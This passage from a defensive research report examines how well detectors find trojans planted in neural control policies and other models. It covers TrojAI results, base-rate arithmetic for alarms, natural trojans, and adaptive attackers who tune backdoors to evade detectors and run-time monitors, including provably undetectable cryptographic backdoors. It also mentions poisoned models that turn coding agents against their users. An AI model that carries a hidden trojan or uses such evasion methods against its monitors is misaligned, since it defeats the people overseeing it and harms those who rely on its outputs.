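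The most informative tests ran a detector on models from a later round, which its developers could not have prepared for. No detector did well in these tests. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's second-round detectors did well on the second round but poorly on the third and slightly worse on the fourth. Several of the team's third-round detectors worked on both the second and third rounds, but none worked well on the fourth. ARM-UCSD's third-round detectors did well only on the third round.

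Tests on earlier rounds were more encouraging. By round four, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers had entries that worked on rounds two and four and were reasonable on round three. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme because the team's detectors had become more general. But the team had by then already worked on all three kinds of model. TrinitySRITrojAI also did well in round four but did worse on the earlier two.

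These comparisons use cross-entropy, so some of the failures may be calibration errors that a new threshold would have fixed. A buyer would need labelled models from the new population to choose that threshold.

### New tasks and new networks

A classifier of weights can't be moved to a different architecture, because its inputs are particular weights and another architecture has different ones. TrojAI's ninth round combined three language tasks with three architectures, so Huster and colleagues had to train nine separate classifiers on about 23 models each, and many did poorly. Adding the released test models gave each classifier around 93 models to learn from. All nine then reached an AUC of at least 0.6 on the holdout set, with an average of 0.77.

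To use such a detector on an unusual controller, a buyer would first have to train dozens of clean and trojaned versions of that controller. In some later rounds, TrojAI released only one clean and one trojaned model to encourage methods that need fewer examples.

Trigger searches don't need labelled examples, but someone has to specify what counts as a trigger. Chen and colleagues call their search framework independent of the environment but acknowledge that its criteria for accepting a trigger depend on it. Their outlier rule for ants could be reused on another task, but a criterion like the humanoids' fall requires knowledge of the task. The depth of the search also varies, from 60 steps for ants to what appears to be a single step for two Atari games, where the trigger is a patch on the screen. A one-step search would miss a trigger that takes ten steps to perform.

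Run-time monitors can also work without examples of trojans. Guo and Huang's monitor learns only from clean behaviour, so every trojan is equally new to it. They tested it on trojans built with two methods published in 2020 and 2021. In the games between simulated ants and humanoids, they chose the triggering moves at random, which tests new triggers of a known type.

Their test also assumes that a trojan takes several steps to do harm. The monitor had to recognise a trojan from the first four steps after the trigger. This left time to intervene, because the trojaned policies usually needed at least 7 bad steps in a row to fail at an Atari game and 10 in the simulated contests. A trojan that could do its damage in one step, perhaps by opening a valve, would leave no time to intervene.

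BAIT, a method for language models from the same group as ODSCAN, did transfer on its first attempt. It searches for the sentence that an attacker wants the model to produce. Its developers built it for the first revision of a TrojAI round, then ran it on the second revision without tuning, and it achieved an AUC of 1.00 both times. BAIT relies on language models predicting each word from the ones before it, and a policy that outputs pump settings has no obvious equivalent.

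### Weaker trojans

A trojan can also be unfamiliar because it works less reliably than those in the training set. Attackers may not need a reliable trojan if they can try more than once. If a trojan in a pump policy responds to one trigger in five and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can produce the trigger ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

Reese and colleagues tested detectors on weak trojans in two kinds of language model that NIST had trained but left out of the competition. The first kind answered questions, and to enter the competition, a trojaned model of this kind had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how closely its answers to triggered questions matched the attacker's. Most of the weak ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The researchers ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on these models and the original clean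 ones, and the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05.

That is surprisingly small, given how poorly the trojans worked. The detectors may have been picking up traces of the training procedure instead of a working trojan.

The second test used general-purpose language models. The competition had required an attack success rate above 95% for every trigger in these models, and the test counted any trojan below that rate as weak. Only 12 models were available. Four detectors had perfect AUCs on the original test set, but their results on the weaker trojans varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. With so few models, an AUC near 0.5 is uncertain by perhaps 0.2 or 0.3 either way, but a fall from 1.0 to that level is too large to be explained by chance.

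Neither test involved control policies, and their results differ so much that it would be unwise to use either to predict the result for policies. NIST's leftover models from Randomized LavaWorld might provide an answer, since most of the trojan runs in that environment produced a weak trojan or none.

### Other ways to insert a trojan

Every trojaned policy in TrojAI's four rounds on control policies was trained from random weights and learned its hidden behaviour from an altered reward. Attackers can also add trojans through a software component or after training. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) reports that, in tests on six Atari games, such trojans can rival those planted during training. Rathbun and colleagues used another route, an untrusted simulator.

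TrojAI's evaluators tried methods beyond the altered-reward recipe in experiments that did not become competition rounds. They found that a policy could learn a hidden behaviour by imitating examples, and they planted a trojan in a finished policy for a multi-agent game by training it further. The programme excluded trojans built into a network's architecture because a buyer can compare the network's definition with published designs.

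No published detection rate from the four rounds covers these routes, and detectors may well perform differently on them. SRI's Jacobian detector looks for distortions left by an altered reward, and a trojan planted without changing the reward may not leave them. Weight classifiers may also miss such trojans, because they are trained on networks that learned the ordinary and hidden behaviour together.

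An experiment on language models suggests that even small differences in how a trojan is inserted can affect detection. Reese and colleagues used simple classifiers called linear probes to look for signs of a trojan in models' internal activity. The best probes had an average AUC of 0.998 on models whose training text placed the attacker's response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 on models where the response could come anywhere after it. This placement predicted detectability better than the attack success rate did. Both groups of models came from the same evaluators and the same round, so an attacker who inserted a trojan in an entirely different way could plausibly change the detection rate by more.

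## How many alarms are false when trojaned policies are rare?

Even if a detector catches 95% of trojans of every kind, most of the policies it flags could be clean. The 95% is the chance that the detector flags a trojaned policy. A buyer whose detector has just flagged a pump policy needs to know the chance that the flagged policy is trojaned. That also depends on the base rate, the share of policies on offer that are trojaned.

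### What an alarm means

Suppose a detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and 100 of the 100,000 policies on the market are trojaned. The detector flags 95 of the trojaned policies. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean policies, which is 4,995. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%, are correct.

In general, if $b$ is the base rate, a share $b \times \text{TPR}$ of all policies is trojaned and sets off the alarm, while a share $(1-b) \times \text{FPR}$ is clean and sets it off anyway. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged policy is trojaned:

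$$P(\text{trojaned} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{b \cdot \text{TPR}}{b \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-b)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

With a base rate of one half, as in TrojAI's test sets, the same detector's alarms are right 95% of the time. The rule is easier to use with odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{trojaned} \mid \text{flagged})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{flagged})} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}.$$

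An alarm from this detector always multiplies the odds of a trojan by 95/5, or 19. Even odds become 19 to 1, but odds of 1 to 999 become only 19 to 999.

The reasoning comes from computer intrusion detection, an older field. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered a small computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them caused by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall only to 58%. When intrusions are rare, the share of alarms that are right depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate.

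Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and steel mills also suggested to Axelsson that most operators would lose all faith in a device if half of its alarms were false. This would be a problem for a repository that screened thousands of policies but not for a buyer with one policy and one alarm, although the buyer's alarm would be just as likely to be false.

TrojAI's detectors would do worse than the example. In Colorful Memory, the submissions that met the quality cutoff flagged an average of 84.6% of trojaned policies and 10.5% of clean ones, so an alarm multiplied the odds that a policy was trojaned by about 8. If one policy in a thousand were trojaned, 0.8% of alarms would be correct. With the average rates from Safety Gymnasium, 1.1% would be.

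At that base rate, a detector that caught 95% of trojans would need a false-positive rate below 0.095% for even half of its alarms to be right. Demonstrating such a rate would take about 3,150 clean policies with no alarms, but the largest reinforcement-learning test set has 296 policies in all.

A second detector with the same error rates could help. If its errors were independent of the first's, alarms from both would multiply the odds of a trojan by 361, making the chance 27% instead of the 1.9% after one alarm. But the competitors' detectors tended to misjudge the same policies. If both detectors flagged exactly the same policies, the second alarm would add no information and the chance would stay at 1.9%.

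### What a clean verdict means

In the same market of 100,000 policies, the detector passes 5 trojaned policies and 94,905 clean ones, so a policy that passes has a 99.995% chance of being clean. But 99.9% of the policies were clean to begin with, so even if a program passed every policy, 99.9% of those it passed would be clean.

| Base rate | Alarms that are right | Passed policies that are clean | Clean policies before any test |
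|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 99.4% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 99.95% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 99.995% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.19% | 99.9995% | 99.99% |

Passing the detector cuts the odds that a policy is trojaned by a factor of 19 at every base rate. If one in a thousand policies is trojaned, the risk for a policy that passes falls to about 1 in 19,000. But even with a much worse detector that missed half of the trojans, 99.95% of the policies it passed would still be clean. Buyers can therefore learn almost nothing about a detector from a vendor's claim that more than 99.9% of cleared policies are clean.

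### Setting a threshold by cost

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that, for computer networks, acting on every alarm is expensive when hackers are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Which error to risk depends on how much harm each would do.

Let $C_M$ be the cost of a missed trojan, $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm, and $p$ the chance that a policy is trojaned, given its score. Passing the policy has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$, and flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_F$. Flagging is cheaper when

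$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

Together with Bayes' rule, this gives a rule for the score $s$ itself. The buyer should flag the policy when

$$\frac{P(s \mid \text{trojaned})}{P(s \mid \text{clean})} > \frac{1-b}{b} \times \frac{C_F}{C_M}.$$

The left side is how many times more common the score is among trojaned policies than among clean ones. The threshold rises as trojans become rarer and falls as missing one becomes more harmful.

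Suppose a flooded town costs \$10 million and a false alarm costs \$10,000 in delay and re-examination. Flagging a policy is then worthwhile whenever the chance that it is trojaned exceeds about 0.1%, so the buyer should act on an alarm that has a 1.9% chance of being right. The table gives the average cost per policy for three invented thresholds of one detector and for two rules that need no detector, assuming that re-examination is always correct and ignoring the small cost of re-examining trojaned policies.

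| Rule | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass every policy | \$1,000 | \$10,000 | \$100,000 | \$1,000,000 |
| High threshold: catches 80%, flags 0.5% of clean | **\$250** | \$2,050 | \$20,050 | \$200,045 |
| Middle threshold: catches 95%, flags 5% of clean | \$550 | **\$1,000** | \$5,495 | \$50,450 |
| Low threshold: catches 99%, flags 20% of clean | \$2,010 | \$2,098 | **\$2,980** | \$11,800 |
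| Flag every policy | \$9,999 | \$9,990 | \$9,900 | **\$9,000** |

The cheapest rule is different at each base rate, and it depends just as much on the costs. At a base rate of one in ten, even the low threshold misses too many trojans, and the buyer should re-examine every policy. At one in a thousand, if a missed trojan cost only \$100,000, the high threshold would be cheapest at about \$70 per policy, compared with \$100 for passing every policy and about \$505 for the middle threshold.

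If a detector's scores are probabilities for a population that is half trojaned, the buyer can convert them to a base rate of $b$ by multiplying the odds by $b/(1-b)$. A score of 0.62 in the competition, or odds of 1.63 to 1, becomes a probability of 0.16% when one policy in a thousand is trojaned. With the \$10 million trojan, that is still just high enough to flag the policy. The conversion works only if the scores are well calibrated, and those of several highly ranked detectors were not.

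### Why the base rate is unknown

A brief search of web and news reports in late 2026 found no documented case of a trojaned control policy in real use. The base rate could still be above zero, because a trojan that nobody has triggered causes no incident to report.

The documented attacks did not use trojaned control policies. Kovacs (2026), in *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors*, reports a warning from US agencies about attacks on programmable logic controllers, industrial computers that run many plants using programs that engineers write, not learned policies. According to PostQuantum's *AI Security*, a consultant's website, the security company JFrog found about a hundred malicious models in February 2024, but they contained ordinary malware that runs when somebody opens the file. The consultant also knows of no trojan attack that has caused a real accident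 with a self-driving car. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, describe how poisoned datasets and model files can turn coding agents against their users. This shows that attackers can use datasets and model files to plant trojans, but not how often they do so against controllers.

A survey with today's detectors could not establish how common trojaned policies are. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) mentions a scan of 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Suppose a scan of control policies on that scale used a detector that catches 95% of trojaned policies and falsely flags 5% of clean ones. It would flag 5% of the policies if none were trojaned and 5.09% if one in a thousand were. To tell these cases apart, the surveyor would need to know the false-positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point for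 clean policies from every vendor in the survey.

Axelsson admitted that his base rate was subjective and called for measurements. But even an accurate average would mislead some buyers, because attackers choose their targets. Suppose that 80 of the 100 trojans in the imaginary market are among 1,000 policies for the water networks of large cities. For those cities, the base rate is 8%, and an alarm has a 62% chance of being right. For everyone else, the base rate is about 0.02%, and an alarm has a 0.4% chance of being right. A city that used the market average would calculate a chance of only 1.9% and might dismiss the alarm.

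A buyer should therefore estimate the chance that its policy is trojaned from its own situation: who would gain from sabotaging the plant, who trained the policy, and how many people could have altered the file since. The estimate will be rough, but the cost table can show whether the decision would change if the estimate were ten times too high or too low.

### What sets off false alarms

Many of TrojAI's false alarms came from ordinary errors by badly trained models. Reese and colleagues also blame adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a trained network. A patch that fools a clean network can look just like a trigger. The evaluators tried to make their models resistant to such inputs, but competitors still had to build filters for false alarms.

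Clean policies from an unfamiliar source could cause even more false alarms. Axelsson discusses a US military evaluation in which intrusion detectors caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new, but their false-alarm rates did not rise to match. He suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the normal traffic. TrojAI's clean test policies likewise come from the same training process as the examples given to competitors, so detectors may have higher false-positive rates on another vendor's policies than TrojAI measured.

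A third cause is the natural trojan, a weakness that arises in ordinary training and looks like a trojan although nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts satellite images by type of facility. If most of the schools in its training images have a soccer field and few military bases do, the network may learn to treat a soccer field as a sign of a school. An army could then hide a base from the network by building a soccer field there.

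To find clean models that might have such weaknesses, they took each team's best detector in TrojAI's first twelve rounds and picked out the clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged. They found 126 among 1,730 clean models, or 7%. The share was between 4% and 14% in nine rounds and 3% or less in the other three. None of these rounds involved control policies.

Some of those models may have been misjudged by chance. If four teams each flagged 10% of clean models at random, about 5% of the clean models would be flagged by at least two teams. Chance is less likely to explain the patterns that Reese and colleagues found in some rounds. In round 5, which used text classifiers, half of the 36 misjudged models were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of eleven datasets in the round. In rounds 4 and 5, the misjudged models also tended to have had stronger adversarial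 training. But the patterns did not hold in every round, and the researchers did not establish that these models had exploitable weaknesses.

In a second experiment, the researchers directly searched each traffic-sign classifier from round 11 for patches that made it misread signs. They tried three patch sizes, both on the sign and in the background, and ran each search from five random starts. The smallest patches on the sign resembled the triggers planted in the round's trojaned models.

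Large patches fooled clean and trojaned models alike, probably because the patch became the most prominent object in the image. On the trojaned models, some of the small patches were rediscovered triggers. Excluding those, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, compared with almost 100% for planted triggers. Plain black patches, random noise and unfamiliar signs usually did much worse than the optimised patches, so the pattern mattered, not just the obstruction.

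Reese and colleagues concluded that natural weaknesses did not appear to distort the competition's scores, but they also wrote, in the lessons at the end of their report, that such weaknesses often led to false positives. The choice of round may explain the conflict. Round 11 had only one commonly misjudged clean model out of 108, so it offered little evidence about what caused false alarms in rounds that had many.

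In a third experiment, they fine-tuned a network on more than a million satellite images and checked whether its errors varied with cloud cover, season, time of day or map zone. For military facilities, the error rate in images taken between 8 and 9 a.m. differed from the rate at other times by much more than chance would explain. They did not test whether models with larger differences of this kind set off more false alarms, leaving that for future work.

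*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports stronger natural trojans. It examined 56 image and text models from public sources and found 315 natural trojans, with at least one in every model. One patch covering 0.9% of a picture made an image classifier give the same wrong answer for 94% of 50,000 test images. Adding the word "tomatoes" reversed a text model's verdict on 90% of film reviews. Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 trojans.

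These results don't contradict the 80% ceiling in round 11. TrojAI's models had some training against adversarial examples, and its researchers considered only patches similar to the planted triggers. Tao and colleagues looked for many kinds of trigger in models that other people had trained for ordinary use. A buyer's policy may be more like those models than like TrojAI's.

*EX-RAY* (Liu and Shen, 2021) tries to remove false alarms by checking whether a suspected trigger is made of the same features that normally distinguish the two classes. If it is, the trigger is probably natural rather than planted. On thousands of models, including those from TrojAI's rounds 2 to 4, this check removed 78–100% of one scanner's false positives but increased its false negatives by up to 30%. If the detection rate stayed the same, removing 78% of false positives would multiply the odds that an alarm is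 right by about 4.5.

*DECK* (2022) instead retrained 14 clean models that a top TrojAI detector had wrongly flagged, to keep their classes further apart. The detector then flagged none of them. This supports the view that natural weaknesses caused the alarms, although retraining could also have removed some other cause.

### When the weakness is real

Nobody seems to have made a comparable count of natural trojans in control policies, though they can occur. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The opponent plays Go badly, but its moves lead KataGo into serious blunders, and human experts can learn to do the same. Nobody had planted this weakness in KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*,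 later tried three defences, and newly trained opponents beat all of them.

A trigger search like Chen and colleagues' accepts any sufficiently damaging sequence of moves, planted or not, so it could well report KataGo as trojaned. Guo and colleagues argue that the triggers PolicyCleanse found are not natural trojans, because it found none in clean agents and most of the moves it recovered resembled the planted ones. That is reasonable evidence for their games, but the opponent in their search acts for only 10 or 40 steps, so the search would miss a natural weakness that takes longer to exploit.

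Whether such an alarm is an error depends on what the buyer wants to know. Tao and colleagues consider natural and planted trojans equally dangerous because attackers can exploit both. The engineer responsible for the tank has good reason to agree, because a policy that floods the town in response to an unusual pair of pressures is dangerous whether or not someone planted the weakness. Suppose that three-fifths of the 4,995 false alarms in the imaginary market came from natural trojans. Then 61% of all alarms would flag a policy that an attacker could exploit, although only 1.9% would flag one with a planted trojan.

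For a buyer deciding whether to trust the supplier, the alarm is still false. It could lead the buyer to accuse an honest firm and replace its policy with one that has a similar weakness. If almost every policy has a natural trojan, as Tao and colleagues found for image and text models, then flagging them all gives the buyer no reason to prefer one supplier over another. The threat also differs because an attacker must find a natural trojan's trigger, which usually takes access to the policy or a good imitation of it, whereas whoever plants a trojan already knows the trigger.

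A trigger search returns the moves or readings that caused the failure, so the buyer can replay them in a simulator, check whether a real attacker could produce them, and ask the supplier to retrain the policy. A weight classifier returns only a score, which can't show whether there is a weakness to fix.

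## Why do detection rates fall when the attacker knows the detector?

TrojAI's evaluators fixed each set of trojaned policies before the teams submitted detectors for it. A real attacker can get hold of the detector first, then adjust the trojan until the detector misses it. Detection rates can fall a long way against an adaptive attacker like this, although hiding a trojan sometimes weakens it too.

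### The argument

The case against relying on published rates has four steps:

1. A detector measures a property that is more common among the trojaned policies in its test population than among the clean ones.
2. A policy can have a hidden behaviour without having that property.
3. An attacker who knows what the detector measures can therefore build a trojan that lacks the property.
4. So the published rate holds only for attackers who did not try to evade the detector.

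Whether an attacker who knows the detector can evade it depends mostly on whether the hidden behaviour needs the property the detector measures. In LavaWorld, the trojaned policies had probably trained for longer than the clean ones, and a detector could pick up on that. But a policy doesn't need long training to walk into lava, so an attacker could remove this clue and lose almost nothing. PolicyCleanse looks for a large loss of reward, which an attacker who wants the policy to lose a game can't avoid without making the trojan less harmful.

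The conclusion is also slightly too strong, because the detection rate could stay the same if an attacker tries to evade the detector and fails. A test on trojans that nobody tried to hide can't show whether that would happen.

Detection rates can fall sharply even if only some attackers adapt. Suppose a detector catches 95% of ordinary trojans and wrongly flags 5% of clean policies, and half of all attackers learn to make their policies score exactly like clean ones. The detector then flags only 5% of those attackers' policies, so its overall true-positive rate drops to 50%. Passing the detector now cuts the odds that a policy is trojaned by a factor of only 1.9, down from 19.

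In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared eight attacks and fourteen defences for image classifiers on one software platform. They found that most individual defences were vulnerable to adaptive attacks, and that developers usually tested their defences only against attackers who did not adapt. They also pointed out that TrojAI did not allow adaptive tests because its attacks were fixed.

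### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, let attackers respond to detectors. On its website, the organisers asked, "How hard is it to detect hidden functionality that is trying to stay hidden?" They offered \$50,000 in prizes, and 70 teams submitted entries. The contest used image classifiers, not control policies, but a search in late 2026 found no later contest with a track for evasive trojans. The 2024 competition that FEUD entered tested instead whether people could recognise recovered triggers.

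Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) trained 3,000 networks for the detection track of the competition they describe in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*. Half were trojaned, with trojans designed to make them resemble clean networks. They divided the networks equally into training, validation and test sets. The three baseline detectors were Neural Cleanse and ABS, which search for triggers, and MNTD, which learns a set of test inputs and classifies networks by how they respond.

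The best baseline had an AUC of 0.737, while the winning team, Exness, reached 0.9998. For most of the datasets, Exness used a simple form of weight analysis, computing summary statistics for each layer's parameters and fitting simple regressions to them.

In the evasive-trojan track, the entrants were the attackers. Each submission contained 200 trojaned networks for reading handwritten digits. The organisers specified the triggers and the wrong answers, and every trojan needed an attack success rate above 97%. A server then ran three detectors on the networks and recorded the highest AUC, which entrants tried to minimise. One detector was MNTD, which the server retrained on each submission. Another used the networks' accuracy. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge website, the third stamped random patterns on inputs, because a carelessly made trojan often responds to patterns other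 than its own trigger.

For the final round, the organisers trained 1,000 new digit classifiers, half of them trojaned with a method from NJUST, the team that had come second in the evasive track. Entrants then tried to detect those trojans.

| Track | Measure | Organisers' baselines | Top three entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUC | 0.629–0.737 | 0.9998, 0.9996, 0.995 |
| Predicting the attacker's chosen label | Accuracy | 28.6–55.7% | 98.6%, 96.2%, 95.5% |
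| Locating the trigger | Overlap with the true area | 5.5–6.6% | 28.4%, 28.1%, 11.1% |
| Evasive trojans (lower is better) | Highest AUC of three detectors | 0.941 for standard trojans, 0.739 for evasive ones | 0.493, 0.526, 0.542 |
| Final round | AUC | 0.490–0.603 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.997 |

The scores make the trojans look slightly more evasive than they were. An AUC of 0.30 counted as excellent evasion, but a defender who reversed that detector's scores would get 0.70. Mazeika and colleagues found this flaw in their metric but report that the winning trojans still beat the baseline ones after allowing for it. The MNTD result is the most striking because the detector did no better than chance even after training on trojans from the same submission.

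Entrants removed the properties that the track's detectors measured and kept attack success above 97%, which supports the argument's second and third steps for those detectors.

The final round shows that detection rates depend heavily on which side goes last. New detectors easily caught the same trojans that had evaded the known ones, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that evading existing detectors is not a strong assurance of evading all possible detectors. They also suggest that it may be hard to plant a trojan without leaving a large mark on a network's parameters. That would help weight analysis, but the contest ended before attackers could try to evade the new detectors, so the perfect scores don't show how hard that would have been.

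### What evasion costs the attacker

The main counterargument is that an attacker may have to weaken the trojan to hide it. Feng, Tao and colleagues tested this on their own detector, DECREE, in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023). DECREE examines image encoders, networks that turn each picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. A trojaned encoder gives nearly the same list for every picture that carries the trigger. DECREE searches for the smallest patch that has this effect and flags the encoder if the patch is small enough. In its main test, it caught 330 of 333 trojaned encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones.

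Feng and colleagues then acted as an attacker who knew all this. They trained ten encoders at each strength of evasion to give less similar lists for triggered pictures, and the table shows the averages.

| Strength of evasion | Attack success | Ordinary accuracy | DECREE's patch measure (flags below 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 76.2% | 0.056 |
| Mild | 93.6% | 73.0% | 0.084 |
| Medium | 69.9% | 72.5% | 0.140 |
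| Strong | 31.0% | 72.1% | 0.276 |

With mild evasion, the trojan stayed effective but DECREE still caught it. With medium evasion, the encoders passed DECREE's test, but attack success fell from 99.9% (the figure in the main text) to 69.9%. The attack and the detector depend on almost the same thing. The trojan works by moving every triggered picture to one place in the encoder's output, and DECREE tests for that crowding.

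Even so, evading DECREE may reduce attack success by less than 30 percentage points, because the experiment skipped the settings closest to the threshold. If attack success falls steadily between the mild and medium settings, the attack would still succeed about 87% of the time on an encoder that barely passes. An attacker who can try more than once may also accept a 70% success rate.

The experiment also tried only one way of hiding. DECREE looks for small patches, and it missed a published attack whose trigger is spread over the whole picture. An adaptive test measures only the evasions its testers think of, and developers testing their own detector have little reason to look for the most damaging one.

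*SpecGuard* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a different kind of system. It describes a run-time detector that compares a model's output with the suggestions of a second "draft" model. Under mild pressure from an attacker who knew the draft model, the trojan remained fully effective, but the detector's AUC was still 0.92. As the pressure increased, detection fell towards chance, but attack success also fell, first to 23%, then to 6%, and then to zero.

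Evading a detector does not always make an attack less successful, however. The winners of the evasive track lost little or no attack success, and Pang and colleagues found that an attacker could improve effectiveness and evasiveness together. Evasion seems to reduce attack success more when the detector measures something close to the harm itself than when it measures a side effect of how the attacker planted the trojan.

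### Private, combined and retrained detectors

A buyer could keep its detector secret, and the final round offers some support for this, since attackers who had not seen the new detectors failed to evade them. But an attacker may not need to know the exact detector. The server in the evasive track never scored entries against Neural Cleanse or ABS, yet both did worse on NJUST's trojans than on the organisers' own evasive ones. NJUST could have practised against them, as both were public. Hiding a trojan from one detector may also partly hide it from others. Secrecy should therefore help most when the detector measures something that public ones don't.

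Attackers can also learn about a detector from its verdicts. According to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), entrants in the evasive track could submit five sets of networks a day from 19 July to 17 October, or about 450 sets in all, before the final scoring began. A model repository that scans uploads and tells the uploader the result would give attackers the same kind of practice. A buyer who examines one policy from each supplier and keeps the score private reveals much less about the detector.

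Combining detectors forces the attacker to evade several at once. In TrojAI, Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors improved results on test data, especially when the detectors came from different teams, but that the benefit on holdout data varied. None of those trojans had been adapted to evade the combination. In the evasive track, the highest AUC among three detectors counted, so entrants had to evade all three, and they did. A combination would be stronger if evading one detector made a trojan easier for another to detect. Combining detectors can also cause more false alarms if the buyer rejects a policy whenever any one detector flags it.

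MNTD failed even though it was trained on evasive trojans. More examples can't help if the responses a detector measures no longer differ between clean and trojaned networks. One of the successful detectors in the final round read the networks' parameters directly. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) likewise changed what a detector for image classifiers measures after adaptive attacks had defeated it, and the new version caught those attacks with a precision above 90%. Developers can only make such changes for attacks they already know about, and the attacker can then adapt again.

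### Trojans that no practical detector can find

Some trojans may be impossible for any practical detector to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that such trojans exist for certain classifiers, under the standard cryptographic assumption that some problems are too hard to solve in any realistic amount of computing time.

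"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that a dishonest trainer can add a trojan to any model using a digital signature scheme, which lets anyone check a signature but only the holder of a secret key create one. An input with a valid signature triggers the trojan. A buyer who can run the model but not look inside it would in effect have to forge a signature to find a trigger by testing inputs.

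Their other result covers buyers who have the architecture, the weights and even the training data. It applies to learning over random features, a method in which the program picks part of the model at random and trains only the rest. The trainer can tamper with the random choices in a way that no efficient test can distinguish from genuine randomness, even when the buyer dictates the training algorithm and the data.

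These two results rule out a detector that finds every possible trojan in every kind of model, but they don't show that trojans in ordinary control policies are undetectable. A buyer with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, and the full-access proof doesn't cover networks like TrojAI's policies, in which every layer is trained. Both results are about supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled examples rather than rewards. They also concern inspection before the trigger appears, so they don't rule out a monitor that notices the harmful action when it happens.

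Attackers who only poison training data cannot get this kind of protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker whose rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of training examples. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise, and suppose that training on $m$ labelled examples plants the trojan. A defender who has $m$ such examples can run the same training and observe when the resulting model misbehaves. If the trojan fails on at most a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and fires on at most a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, the defender's copy satisfies

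$$\Pr[\text{copy}(x) \neq V(x)] \leq \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1).$$

An attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels to plant a rule that is too hard to learn, and a defender with enough examples can learn any rule the attacker does plant. Kaneko tested this on four language models. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard. This limit doesn't apply to Goldwasser and colleagues' trojans because they enter through the training randomness or the weights instead of the labels.

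The result is of limited use to someone buying a policy, because the defender needs inputs already labelled as triggers, and a buyer will rarely have these before an attack. The proof also covers only reconstructing a trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a trojan exists.

### Adaptive tests on control policies

A search in late 2026 found only one test of a control-policy detector against an attacker who knew how it worked. Guo and colleagues tested their own method, PolicyCleanse, against adaptive attacks on policies for two-player games and concluded that it was robust. That is plausible for an attacker who wants the policy to lose, because losing these games always lowers the policy's reward.

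However, the robustness may not extend beyond games. An attacker who wanted to wear out a town's pumps could do so while leaving the pump policy's reward almost unchanged, and so evade the search without giving up much. For their own search, Plan2Cleanse, Chen and colleagues suggest that the examiner can define other kinds of failure and add them to the reward, which protects against any harm the examiner thinks to include.

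Chen and colleagues' main experiments with Plan2Cleanse include no trojan designed to evade its search. The closest are the phone-network trojans that seldom respond to their triggers, and the search found these less often than the others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers and recommend repeating it from different random seeds. An attacker who knew the search's depth and budget could try to choose triggers it would miss, and results on trojans that merely respond seldom don't show how often that would work.

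Run-time monitors measure a policy's behaviour as it runs, which ought to make them harder to evade. Guo and Huang tested their monitor on hard-coded trojans, which bypass the policy's learned parameters. Methods that try to recover the trigger through gradients or optimisation failed on these trojans, while the monitor had an AUC of about 0.87. This shows that the monitor can detect trojans planted in a different way, but not that it can detect a trojan whose harmful actions resemble normal ones.

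*BehaviorGuard* describes drift in a policy's actions as a "robust, universal clue" and cites TrojDRL and BackdooRL among its examples. Both attacks are several years older than the paper's monitor, so their designers had no reason to evade it. *TMT* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Its developers fit it only to runs without a trigger, so it doesn't depend on examples of known trojans. But it inspects the policy's internal activity, and an attacker who controls the training may be able to make triggered activity look more normal. The difficulty would depend on how much the policy's internal activity has to differ from normal for the robot to carry out the harmful action.

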